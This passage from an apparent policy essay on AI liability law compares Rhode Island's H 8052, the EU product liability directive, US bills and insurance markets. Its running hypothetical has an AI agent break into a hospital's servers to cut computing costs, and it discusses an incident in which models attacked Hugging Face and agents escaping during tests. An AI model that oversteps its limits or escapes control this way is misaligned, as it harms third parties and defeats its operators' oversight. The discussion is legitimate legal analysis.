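| Only the logistics firm | $5 million |
| Both companies | Up to $20 million, if the victims can prove the developer's negligence |

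If the firm was careless, perhaps because it gave the agent unrestricted internet access, the developer would probably owe nothing under the bill. The victims could then collect only the firm's $5 million, and they would lose $15 million because the firm was careless. Developers would have a strong reason to blame their customers, and the bill's wording seems to require the hospital to prove that the customer was careful.

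Weil's testimony defends the exclusion by arguing that careless users are already liable. That is little help to the patients if the user cannot pay. Legislators could solve this by making the developer pay the victims first and then letting it recover what it can from the user.

### The agent's state of mind

Some torts require intent. For these, H 8052 contains the same presumption that H 5224 did. If a person who acted as the agent did would probably have had the relevant state of mind, the court presumes that the agent had it too. The developer can try to rebut this, for example by using logs as evidence that the agent mistook the hospital's servers for machines the firm had rented, but it cannot argue that AI systems are incapable of mental states.

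For claims under the bill, this presumption would settle whose intent counts, the question that makes the Hugging Face attack so hard to classify. But it applies only to torts, so the hospital would be safer suing for interference with its computers than relying on the criminal law against hacking.

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) objects that the presumption in S 0358 would make cases much easier for plaintiffs to win. TechNet (2026), the technology industry group that also opposed California's bill, told Rhode Island's legislators that AI systems have no intent and only produce outputs from statistical patterns. But courts already infer people's intent from their conduct, and the presumption only extends that method to AI agents.

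### Harm from incompetence and harm from a wrong goal

The bill gives developers two defences. Under one, a developer owes nothing if its model met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. For example, it would not have to pay if its system missed a tumour on a scan and a competent radiologist would have missed it too. This defence fails in the hospital example, because no competent technician would cut computing costs by breaking into a hospital's servers.

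In H 5224, this defence applied only to the new strict liability. H 8052 makes it an "absolute defense" to claims under existing law as well, which could leave some victims worse off than they are now. For example, a developer might know that a cheap update would stop its driving software from causing a certain kind of crash, but not install it. Careful human drivers sometimes have the same kind of crash. A pedestrian hurt by the software in such a crash can sue the developer for negligence today, but under H 8052 the developer would have a complete defence.

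The other defence covers a "capabilities failure", in which the AI performs worse than its user intended or could reasonably expect, but does nothing that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. Suppose the logistics firm's agent tries to cut the computing bill by moving the firm's data to a cheaper provider with a good reputation. The provider's system fails, and medicines reach a hospital late. The agent did its job badly, but a human manager would not be liable for making the same reasonable choice, so the developer would not be either.

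An agent that takes over the hospital's computers may be very good at its job, since the computing bill does fall. The harm comes from how it reached its goal, which is a good reason to treat it differently from an incompetent agent. A user notices incompetence and can stop paying for the agent, so its developer already has a commercial reason to improve it. But a user may be quite happy with an agent that gets results by harming a stranger.

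In *Liability for AI Harms*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Weil said the Rhode Island bill and a similar one in New York were designed to target misalignment, in which an AI does something neither its users nor its makers intended. The bills created no new liability for deliberate misuse by humans, partly for political reasons, since opponents can easily compare such liability to suing a knife manufacturer over a stabbing.

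The legal test only roughly matches the distinction between incompetence and wrong goals. If a delivery robot fails to notice a red light and hits a cyclist, it has no wrong goal, but the developer would be liable because a human who did the same would be negligent. This helps victims in practice, because a court can usually establish from an agent's logs what it did, while even the developer may be unable to say what goal it had.

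### Why Weil wants liability without fault

Weil mainly objects that courts applying negligence law examine too few of a developer's decisions. When someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Weil expects courts in AI cases to similarly ask whether the developer left out some established safety technique, but not whether it should have released such an agent at all.

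Weil argues that this is inadequate because the established techniques do not work well enough and nobody yet knows how to make the most powerful systems reliably safe. A developer could follow its industry's best practice and still release an agent that breaks into hospitals. Weil sees the same weakness in the test for defective design in American product liability law.

Strict liability would make the developer consider the whole risk. *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil's essay for the magazine Noema, argues that this need not hold back useful innovation. If an AI system does more good than harm, the developer and its customers can pay for the harm and still be better off. Only systems whose expected harm comes close to their benefits would become unprofitable, and Weil thinks developers should be cautious with those.

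This reasoning fails if the harm is larger than any company could pay for. Weil proposes punitive damages, awarded on top of the victim's actual loss, for near misses that could easily have been much worse. The break-in at one hospital might count as a near miss for a break-in at 1,000 hospitals.

In Weil's example, a $10 trillion catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, so the expected loss is $10 billion, but no court could collect more than $1 trillion. For the developer's expected liability to equal that loss, near misses would need a 1-in-100 chance of happening, with a $1 trillion award each time. If they are much rarer than that, Weil accepts that regulators would have to step in. H 8052 does not provide for punitive damages.

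### What a $3 million precaution is worth

Suppose a developer is strictly liable for the $20 million loss in the hospital example, and there is a 30 per cent chance of that loss each year. The developer could reduce the chance to 10 per cent by spending $3 million a year on better training. Its average yearly loss would fall from $6 million to $2 million, so spending $3 million would save it $4 million.

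The table shows what the developer can expect to pay each year, assuming the logistics firm is careful and the developer can afford any award.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $3 million |
| Average loss to the hospital and patients | $6 million | $2 million |
| Total cost to everyone | $6 million | $5 million |
| Developer's cost under strict liability | $6 million | $5 million |
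| Developer's cost under negligence, if a court would spot the omission | $6 million | $3 million |
| Developer's cost under negligence, if no court would spot it | $0 | $3 million |

A strictly liable developer buys the precaution because it saves the developer $1 million a year. The developer would turn down a $5 million precaution with the same effect because it would cost more than the harm it prevented. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank where Weil is a senior fellow, says more generally that strict liability encourages spending on safety until another dollar prevents only a dollar of harm.

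Negligence also works well if a court would notice the missing precaution, because the developer would then pay $3 million to avoid an expected bill of $6 million. But the best precaution might be a change in training that only the developer's engineers know about. If no court would discover that the developer skipped this change, the developer saves $3 million by skipping it, while the hospital and its patients lose an extra $4 million. On these figures, the developer takes the precaution only if victims have a better than even chance of proving that it should have taken it.

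The same numbers illustrate Weil's point about the SUV. Suppose the developer earns $4 million a year from the agent before any of these costs. Under negligence, it would take the precaution, make $1 million and leave the victims with an average loss of $2 million. Overall, the agent would cost $1 million more than it earned. A strictly liable developer would lose that $1 million itself and so would not release the agent.

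Withholding the agent could still be a mistake if other people benefit from it. If customers gained another $3 million beyond what they paid, the agent would be worth $7 million a year and cost only $5 million. Weil expects developers to raise their prices in such cases. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, in a qualified defence of negligence, argues that negligence law better accounts for the benefits that risky activities bring to others. This objection is serious when a developer cannot collect enough of those benefits to cover its liability, especially when it gives its model away.

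### Dynamite, tigers and dogs

American courts already impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that remain very risky even when people take reasonable care. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example. A related rule covers wild animals such as pet tigers. Weil thinks training and releasing the most advanced AI systems should also count as abnormally dangerous.

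Courts could adopt this view without new legislation, but Weil does not expect them to, because judges would find it strange to treat a type of software development like blasting. With a statute, developers can also know what they will have to pay for before a case reaches court.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would write Weil's classification into law. Developing, training and releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) would count as abnormally dangerous. The developer would be strictly liable, but only for a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A single hospital's loss would probably not qualify. If each hospital lost $12 million and all of it counted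 as property damage, the developer would become liable on that ground once 84 hospitals were hit within a year.

The older rules do not clearly support making the developer liable. A tiger's keeper is liable for its attack, not its breeder, and whoever sets off dynamite is usually liable for the blast, not the manufacturer. The logistics firm looks more like the keeper. But strict liability for dangerous activities is meant for uncommon ones, and running AI agents is now ordinary business, while only a few companies train frontier models. Unlike a tiger breeder, a developer can also retrain its model after a customer starts using it.

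Dogs may be a better comparison for most agents. Under the traditional rule, which many American states have replaced, dog owners were strictly liable only once they had reason to know their dog was dangerous. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, compares agents to dogs and their wild relatives, sorting the agents by how dangerous they are and how firmly a responsible person controls them. Air Canada's chatbot was a Pomeranian because it did little harm and had an obvious owner. Access to money makes an agent much more dangerous. Since the operator often decides what an agent can access, this comparison gives the operator a larger share of the responsibility than Weil's does.

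### Making the operator pay instead

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online essay written after the Hugging Face attack, proposes that whoever deploys an AI model should be as liable for its actions as for their own. OpenAI would be liable for the attack under this proposal, but also under a rule that holds developers liable, because it both trained and deployed the models.

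In the hospital example, if only the logistics firm is liable, the victims receive $5 million. The firm would also have too little reason to pay for safety, since it cannot lose more than it owns. The $3 million precaution would reduce its expected yearly loss from $1.5 million to $0.5 million, so it would not be worth buying even if the firm could retrain the model. Operator liability does give the firm a reason to take cheap precautions of its own, such as restricting the agent's internet access.

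Operator liability is simplest for models that anyone can download, because the person running the model is liable no matter who trained it. For other models, it may be unclear who deployed the agent. In one of the essay's examples, Anthropic remains responsible when it runs its Claude model on Google's hardware. If the logistics firm had subscribed to an agent that ran on the developer's servers, the developer might therefore count as its deployer.

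The essay also calls for companies to be criminally liable. A commenter replied that a farmer whose animals stray onto a neighbour's land has to pay for the damage, but the law does not treat the farmer as a deliberate trespasser. Another commenter made a better argument for liability without fault. Negligence law gives companies a reason not to look for risks in their models. Liability without fault would remove most of that reason, because companies would have to pay whether or not they knew about the risks.

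A bill in Congress from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

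### The opposition in Rhode Island

On 26 March 2026, the House Judiciary Committee recommended holding H 8052 for further study (BillTrack50, *RI H8052*, 2026). Castro's *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (2026) lists it among the AI bills that failed that year. The 2025 bills had also stalled in committee. Legislators passed narrower AI laws in 2026, including one on companion chatbots.

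TechNet argued that strict liability would remove the incentive to invest in safety, because a careful developer would be as liable as a careless one. This is wrong because, as the precaution example shows, care would make accidents rarer and so reduce the compensation a developer has to pay. The argument has more force if a developer is too poor to pay, since it then has less to lose from an accident.

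TechNet also complained that it is very difficult to trace an injury to a particular decision in a model's development. Under H 8052, the hospital would only have to connect its loss to what the agent did, not to a development decision. That difficulty is a much bigger problem for victims under negligence, the rule TechNet prefers.

Another of its objections was that no human standard of care exists for a model that can do almost anything. But under the bill a court would look only at the function the model was performing when it caused the harm. Comparing the model with a human is easy for driving or reading scans, but would be harder for work that no human does, such as supervising thousands of other agents at once.

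Some legal scholars share TechNet's worry about the breadth of strict liability. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes applying it to all AI harm, and Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that different uses and harms need different rules. The Rhode Island bills are narrower than the strict liability that applies to dynamite, because the developer pays only if a human who did what the AI did would have been at fault.

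The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) said that the original developer often cannot see how customers use its model, while the deployer understands the use and can monitor it. It argued that whoever controls a step in an AI model's development should be responsible for that step. When a model generates its own goal, this principle often supports the bill, because the developer controls training. The coalition has a stronger case when a careful customer uses a model in a way its developer could not have anticipated, because the bill might then make the developer pay for a risk it had no opportunity to reduce.

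TechNet's best objection concerns open models, which anyone can download and modify. Their developers usually cannot monitor how they are used, withdraw the copies or charge more to cover the risk. H 8052 would make even a hobbyist who fine-tuned a model and shared it for free strictly liable if nobody who later used or modified it was at fault. PRA Group, a company that buys consumer debts, also considered the bill too broad and asked legislators to confine it to high-risk applications such as frontier models (Wayland, 2026, *Memorandum in Opposition to Rhode Island HB 8052*).

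Restoring the 2025 size threshold would protect hobbyists. The Future of Life Institute's model bill sets another limit, making developers of open models liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. Neither limit would exempt a large company that gives away a powerful model. Such a company chooses to release a model it cannot recall, and an agent that attacks a hospital is just as dangerous when it runs on a free model.

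## Product liability: the European directive of 2024

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* will soon make an AI developer liable without proof of carelessness, but only if its product is defective and the victim is a human being. The directive treats software as a product, like a ladder or a car. In the hospital example, it would help the injured patients but not the hospital.

A directive sets out what member states' own laws must contain. This one applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. By August 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. A directive does not by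 itself create duties between private parties, so patients in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on its existing law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

Models already on sale stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. A substantial modification brings them under the new rules. According to the new directive's introductory recitals, a software update or an AI system's continuous learning can count as such a modification. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and must also create a new danger or increase an existing one.

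### Who counts as the maker

Software is a product under the directive whether it runs on the customer's own machine or on the developer's servers, and the company that develops an AI system is its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exemption would protect the hobbyist whom the Rhode Island bill would have covered. A company that gives away a model as part of its business is not exempt, because the directive covers commercial supply even when the product is free.

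Victims can claim from the maker of the finished product and from the maker of a defective component. If a start-up sells an agent built on another company's defective model, victims can demand the full amount from either company. A company that puts its own name on someone else's agent also counts as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this rule with that of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. The directive would make a company that sells an agent under its own name pay for injuries to people, but not for money the agent lost.

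If the developer is outside the European Union, victims can also claim from the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the Union. A distributor is liable only if nobody can identify one of these companies within the Union and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a request. None of these companies can limit by contract what it owes the victim.

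The logistics firm would not be liable merely for using the agent. But the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who makes a product for their own use, so the firm could be a manufacturer if its engineers had built the agent around the developer's model. The model would then be a component, and its developer could escape liability by proving that the defect came from the firm's design.

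### Whether a self-generated goal is a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. The court considers what the public at large may expect, not what the victim or developer expected. It also considers how people could foreseeably use the product and how any ability to keep learning affects its safety. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the developer could not protect itself by stating in its terms of service that agents sometimes behave unexpectedly.

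Under one recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. This comes very close to the problem of self-generated goals, and it resembles Abungu's argument that developers choose to make their systems unpredictable. But a recital only helps courts interpret the articles, which still require a defect.

The goal alone should not count as a defect, because agents need to set themselves intermediate goals to finish long tasks. The defect in the hospital example is that the agent was prepared to break into a stranger's computers to complete an ordinary office task. Hardly anyone expects cost-cutting software to attack a hospital, so the developer could not reasonably reply that everyone knows agents make mistakes. That reply would be reasonable if the agent had chosen a slow supplier.

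American law has a different difficulty, because one of its definitions of a malfunction depends on what the manufacturer intended. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026) compares AI with an airbag. The maker intends the airbag to inflate when certain physical triggers occur, so an airbag that does this has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is still hurt. An AI developer typically gives its system a safety goal such as "do not crash", so every crash is a malfunction, however careful the developer was. Geistfeld calls the resulting liability a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

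Under that definition, a developer that had trained its model never to enter other people's computers would be strictly liable for the break-in, while a developer that had not done so could argue that its model had not departed from any intention. The European test avoids this odd result because it does not depend on the developer's intentions.

The developer also could not easily argue that the agent was safe when sold and adopted its harmful goal later. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability for a defect that arose after it sold the product. The directive withdraws that defence when the defect comes from software still within the manufacturer's control, which according to the recitals includes machine-learning algorithms. A developer that can still update the model keeps control of it. The developer can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe.

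### What the patients would have to prove

The patients would still have to prove the defect, their injuries and the link between them, but the developer would hold most of the evidence about the defect. Once the patients had presented enough facts to make their claim plausible, the court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs and the results of safety tests. The developer might even have to compile new documents explaining its records.

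Trade secrets would not automatically prevent disclosure. The developer could ask for confidentiality, and the court could limit who sees the documents or attends the hearing. The judge would decide how much the patients' lawyers saw, whereas OpenAI decided how much METR could quote.

The court would presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The developer failed to disclose the evidence it had to disclose.
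- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as their example of an obvious malfunction. The patients could argue that an agent that attacks a hospital when asked to cut a bill is malfunctioning just as obviously. The developer would say that the agent worked as designed and the firm had set it up wrongly. The directive does not define "obvious malfunction". Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Sweden's draft law seems to allow the presumption even when the parties dispute the malfunction.

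If none of these presumptions applied, the patients could argue that technical complexity made proof excessively difficult. They would then need to show only that a defect was likely, without explaining how the model worked. This would help greatly if the model generated the goal itself, since even the developer may not know where the goal came from. The developer could still try to rebut the presumption.

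The link to the injuries might be harder to prove. If the agent's activity shut down the hospital's computers and delayed a patient's operation, the patient would have to show that the delay led to a worse outcome. Courts presume causation when a defect typically causes that kind of damage, but they judge this mainly from similar cases, and few involve AI agents. The patient could again argue that proof is excessively difficult and show that the defect was a likely cause.

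Under the directive, a third party's conduct does not lower what the manufacturer owes for a defective product, so neither carelessness by the logistics firm nor weak security at the hospital would reduce the patients' compensation. This is much better for them than the Rhode Island bill, under which a careless firm could leave victims with only its $5 million.

### The defence that nobody could have found the defect

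Under the development risk defence, a developer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the developer itself knew. If the developer keeps control of the model after release, the standard also includes knowledge that becomes accessible during that time.

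After the incidents of 2026, a developer could hardly claim that break-ins by agents were an unknown danger, but it could argue that no existing test would have revealed this disposition in this model. Courts would have to decide whether knowing about the general danger is enough to defeat the defence. If it isn't, the defence could succeed when the developer tested carefully and found nothing.

The answer would also depend on the country. Finland excludes the defence, while Germany and Sweden plan to keep it for most products. On the same facts, a Finnish patient could therefore receive full compensation and a German patient nothing. Countries that have the defence can remove it for particular categories of product, which could include AI agents, if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

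### Which part of the $20 million is recoverable

Only natural persons, meaning human beings, can claim for their own losses under the directive. It also excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes, damage to data used for professional purposes, and purely financial loss. The hospital therefore cannot recover its $12 million under the directive, even if the agent destroyed its servers. The table assumes the model was defective, the development risk defence failed and the developer can pay.

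| Loss | Amount | Recoverable from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's losses | $12 million | $0 |
| Patients' losses | $8 million | Up to $8 million |
| Total | $20 million | Up to $8 million |

The patients could recover medical expenses, lost income, and compensation for medically recognised psychological harm. National law would determine whether they could also recover for pain and suffering. A patient whose records the agent had read, but who suffered no injury, would have to claim under data protection law instead.

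If the hospital had already compensated its patients, national law might let it take over their claims and recover that money from the developer. The hospital still could not claim its own $12 million under the directive. It would need to sue for that under another law, which usually requires proving negligence.

Leaving out the hospital weakens the developer's reason to be careful. The $3 million precaution in the Rhode Island comparison cut the yearly chance of the accident from 30 to 10 per cent. If the developer has to pay only the patients, the precaution lowers its average yearly liability from $2.4 million to $0.8 million. The developer would not spend $3 million to save $1.6 million, even though the precaution would spare the hospital and its patients an average of $4 million a year. It would need another reason to take the precaution, such as a likely negligence claim from the hospital.

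In the large version, the patients could claim up to $8 billion of the $20 billion loss. National law cannot cap the developer's liability, but that does not help if the developer cannot pay. The directive allows, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent manufacturers, preferably without public money.

### Agents that escape during a test

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A product is on the market once someone commercially supplies it in the Union. Putting a product into service means using it commercially in the Union for the first time when it has not already been on the market, as can happen with a lift.

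A model that is only being tested internally probably meets neither definition. The victim could argue that testing is part of the developer's business, but "use" does not ordinarily include trying out a product. The argument would be much stronger if a developer in the Union used an unreleased model to write the code for its commercial products.

The directive would probably not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, but OpenAI could argue that the version with its filters switched off was a different product that no customer had received. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive anyway, because it is a company and the attack happened before the new rules applied.

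In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori raises another possible defence, in which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori asks whether it is enough for an AI developer to say it did not want the escape or whether its precautions matter. The recital on this defence refers to another person removing the product from the manufacturing process. An AI agent that escapes by itself does not fit that description because it is not a person. But a developer that never marketed the model or used it commercially would not need this defence.

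The European Commission says that the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI safety, applies to advanced models from the start of their large pre-training run. The Act can lead to fines, but these do not compensate victims. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Dutch Green member Kim van Sparrentak called for a liability act covering testing and development at a European Parliament debate in October 2026.

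### What the withdrawn directive would have added

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 and withdrew it in February 2025. The directive would have kept negligence and other fault-based liability but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could, under certain conditions, have presumed that this fault influenced what the AI did.

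Companies could also have used the withdrawn directive, so it might have helped the hospital recover its $12 million. A developer that had carelessly skipped a safety test might have had to prove that the test would have made no difference. If the developer had been careful, the directive would have given the hospital nothing, because there would have been no fault on which to base a presumption.

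It was also meant to cover harms outside product liability, such as discrimination, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. A July 2025 study for the European Parliament concluded that neither directive was adequate for high-risk AI and recommended strict liability, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. High-risk AI is a legal category based largely on what the system is used for, so an office agent like the logistics firm's might not qualify.

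Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament in October 2026 that national governments had been reluctant to adopt the proposal and that no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He said the AI Act and the new product liability rules already addressed some of the same issues. Socialists and Greens wanted the proposal brought back, while the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari objected to more regulation.

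Van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay for the damage. The 2024 directive already puts AI developers in much the same position as charger makers. It also leaves the same gap in both cases, because a company cannot claim under it for damage to a building used only for business.

### American proposals to treat AI as a product

American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle this in federal law. Its definition of an AI system refers to "human- or machine-defined objectives", so it would cover a system that pursues a goal it generated itself. The bill had not left the Senate Judiciary Committee by June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD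 Act*.

Under the bill, a victim could sue a developer for a defective design, an inadequate warning, a broken express promise about the product, or a defective condition that made the product unreasonably dangerous. A victim who claimed a defective design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative was feasible, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. The patients would find this about as hard as proving in a negligence claim what careful training would have been.

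The claim for an unreasonably dangerous condition looks easier, but the bill, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, requires the condition to have existed "at the time of sale or distribution". The patients could argue that the model already had a disposition to break into computers when the developer sold it. If the agent had learned it only after the sale, the patients would be worse off than under the European directive.

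The bill would reach further back in time, however, applying to lawsuits filed after it became law even if the harm happened earlier, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. The bill would make deployers liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, so the logistics firm would probably not be liable for giving an unmodified agent an ordinary task.

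Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) is the other proposal, a model bill for state legislatures. It would apply only to general-purpose models that were trained with 10²⁶ computing operations and could cause death, serious injury or disruption of critical infrastructure if left uncontrolled. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. The bill rejects legal personhood for AI and, like California's rule, would stop a developer from arguing that the model had acted on its own.

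It would also cancel contracts in which a developer shifts its liability onto smaller companies. This would protect the logistics firm from having to reimburse a developer that had much more control over the model. Developers, distributors and deployers could all be liable to the victim, with each one's share depending on how much it contributed to the harm.

The model bill builds on existing state law, which usually lets companies claim for damage to their property. The hospital might therefore recover the cost of damaged servers, which the European directive would not allow. It probably could not recover purely financial losses. To decide whether the model was defective, a court would look at the developer's testing, its safety protocols and the means it gave humans to control the model. A developer that had done well on all of these would have a good chance of avoiding liability for the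 break-in.

In a summary of its bill on catastrophic harm, the Future of Life Institute (2026) concedes that proving a defect is a "significant hurdle" for victims.

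## Compulsory insurance and an industry pool: the nuclear model

A company with no money cannot compensate a victim, even if the victim proves a defect or does not need to prove one. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring companies to carry liability insurance. They could also make a whole industry contribute to losses too large for any single policy, as the United States does with nuclear power plants.

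### Why a poor company takes too little care

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) explains that when a company is judgment-proof, its victims go unpaid and it has too little reason to prevent the harm. Like the logistics firm, a developer with only $5 million would skip the $3 million precaution from the Rhode Island comparison. Cutting the yearly chance of a $20 million loss from 30 to 10 per cent would save the developer just $1 million in expected payouts, because it could pay no more than $5 million of any loss. The precaution would be worth its price only to a developer with at least $15 million to lose.

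Compulsory insurance can correct this. Suppose the law made the developer carry $20 million of cover. An insurer that aimed to break even would charge $6 million a year without the precaution and $2 million with it, so the developer would spend $3 million on the precaution to save $4 million in premiums.

But if the insurer can't tell whether the developer took the precaution, it will charge the same premium either way, and the developer will again save its $3 million. Economists use the term moral hazard for this tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

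Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory for drivers in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Drivers could comply because insurers were willing to sell them policies, but AI companies might have more trouble getting insured.

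### The insurance market in 2026

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because their wording did not mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the vast majority of the risk from AI agents is still covered by such policies, and nobody has priced it.

Insurers have started to withdraw this cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). One of the narrower forms excludes only advertising injury, and the other excludes only injuries and damage from a company's products and finished work.

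The definition of generative AI covers any system that has learned from data and can create content such as text or code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents. That includes the language model behind most AI agents. If the logistics firm's general liability policy included the CG 40 47 exclusion, it would probably pay nothing for the patients' injuries or the damage to the hospital's servers. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) notes that the exclusion can apply even if AI did only a small part of the work.

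Nobody knows how many policies contain these exclusions. Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, counted 4,078 records of them in state filings up to the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. A year earlier there had been none. Each record concerns an insurer's use of a form in one state, and not an individual customer's policy. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, therefore goes further in the title than this count allows. (CGL stands for commercial general liability, the standard business policy.)

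According to CSIS, state regulators have reportedly approved more than 80 per cent of large insurers' requests to exclude AI, but insurers with approval might not use the exclusions. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that in July an executive who had helped write the ISO forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

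Some insurers have gone further than ISO. For professional liability and some other policies, W.R. Berkley wrote an exclusion that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, the logistics firm could lose its cover merely because the hospital's lawyers mentioned AI in their claim, which would leave less money for the hospital. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In July ISO was also drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

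A few specialist firms sell the cover that other insurers are removing. According to CSIS, their policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, which would still be enough for one hospital's $20 million loss. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers the higher limit, but only if the agent passes a safety certification with quarterly outside tests.

A specialist policy might still not cover a break-in. The start-up Testudo designed its policy to cover injury and damage from "reliance on, or interaction with, AI-generated outputs", Big "I" reports. The hospital did not rely on the agent's outputs, and the firm could end up in a dispute with its insurer over whether an intrusion counts as an interaction. Testudo also did not plan to insure AI developers.

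The largest developers also struggle to buy enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in late 2025, which would pay for 15 hospitals in full. Anthropic warned in its stock market prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

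Some AI companies have considered insuring themselves with investors' money (EconoFact, *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?*, 2026). A company can also insure itself through a captive, an insurer that it owns. Setting money aside may help a company plan, but it adds no outside money for victims unless the captive buys cover from other insurers.

### Why one model's fault is hard to insure

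Insurers can cover large losses if the losses don't all happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 logistics firms, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $20 million loss in a given year. On average, one such loss will occur each year. If the accidents are independent, an insurer with $100 million available can pay every claim in all but about one year in 1,700.

If all 1,000 firms run the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average loss is still $20 million a year. But the insurer owes nothing in almost every year and $20 billion in the year the model fails, which could be the first. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". The risk is realistic because, according to Trout and colleagues, over 80 per cent of deployments depend on three model providers.

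Insurers also have few past claims to price from, and those claims soon go out of date. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents can handle tasks 64 times as long after two years, so older agents' accidents are a poor guide to what newer ones might do.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect such worries to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. Such a market seems likely for accidents like the break-in at one hospital, though cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Their forecast is less reassuring about break-ins at 1,000 hospitals at once, because a larger market does not make claims independent if most customers still use the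 same few models.

### How the Price-Anderson Act works

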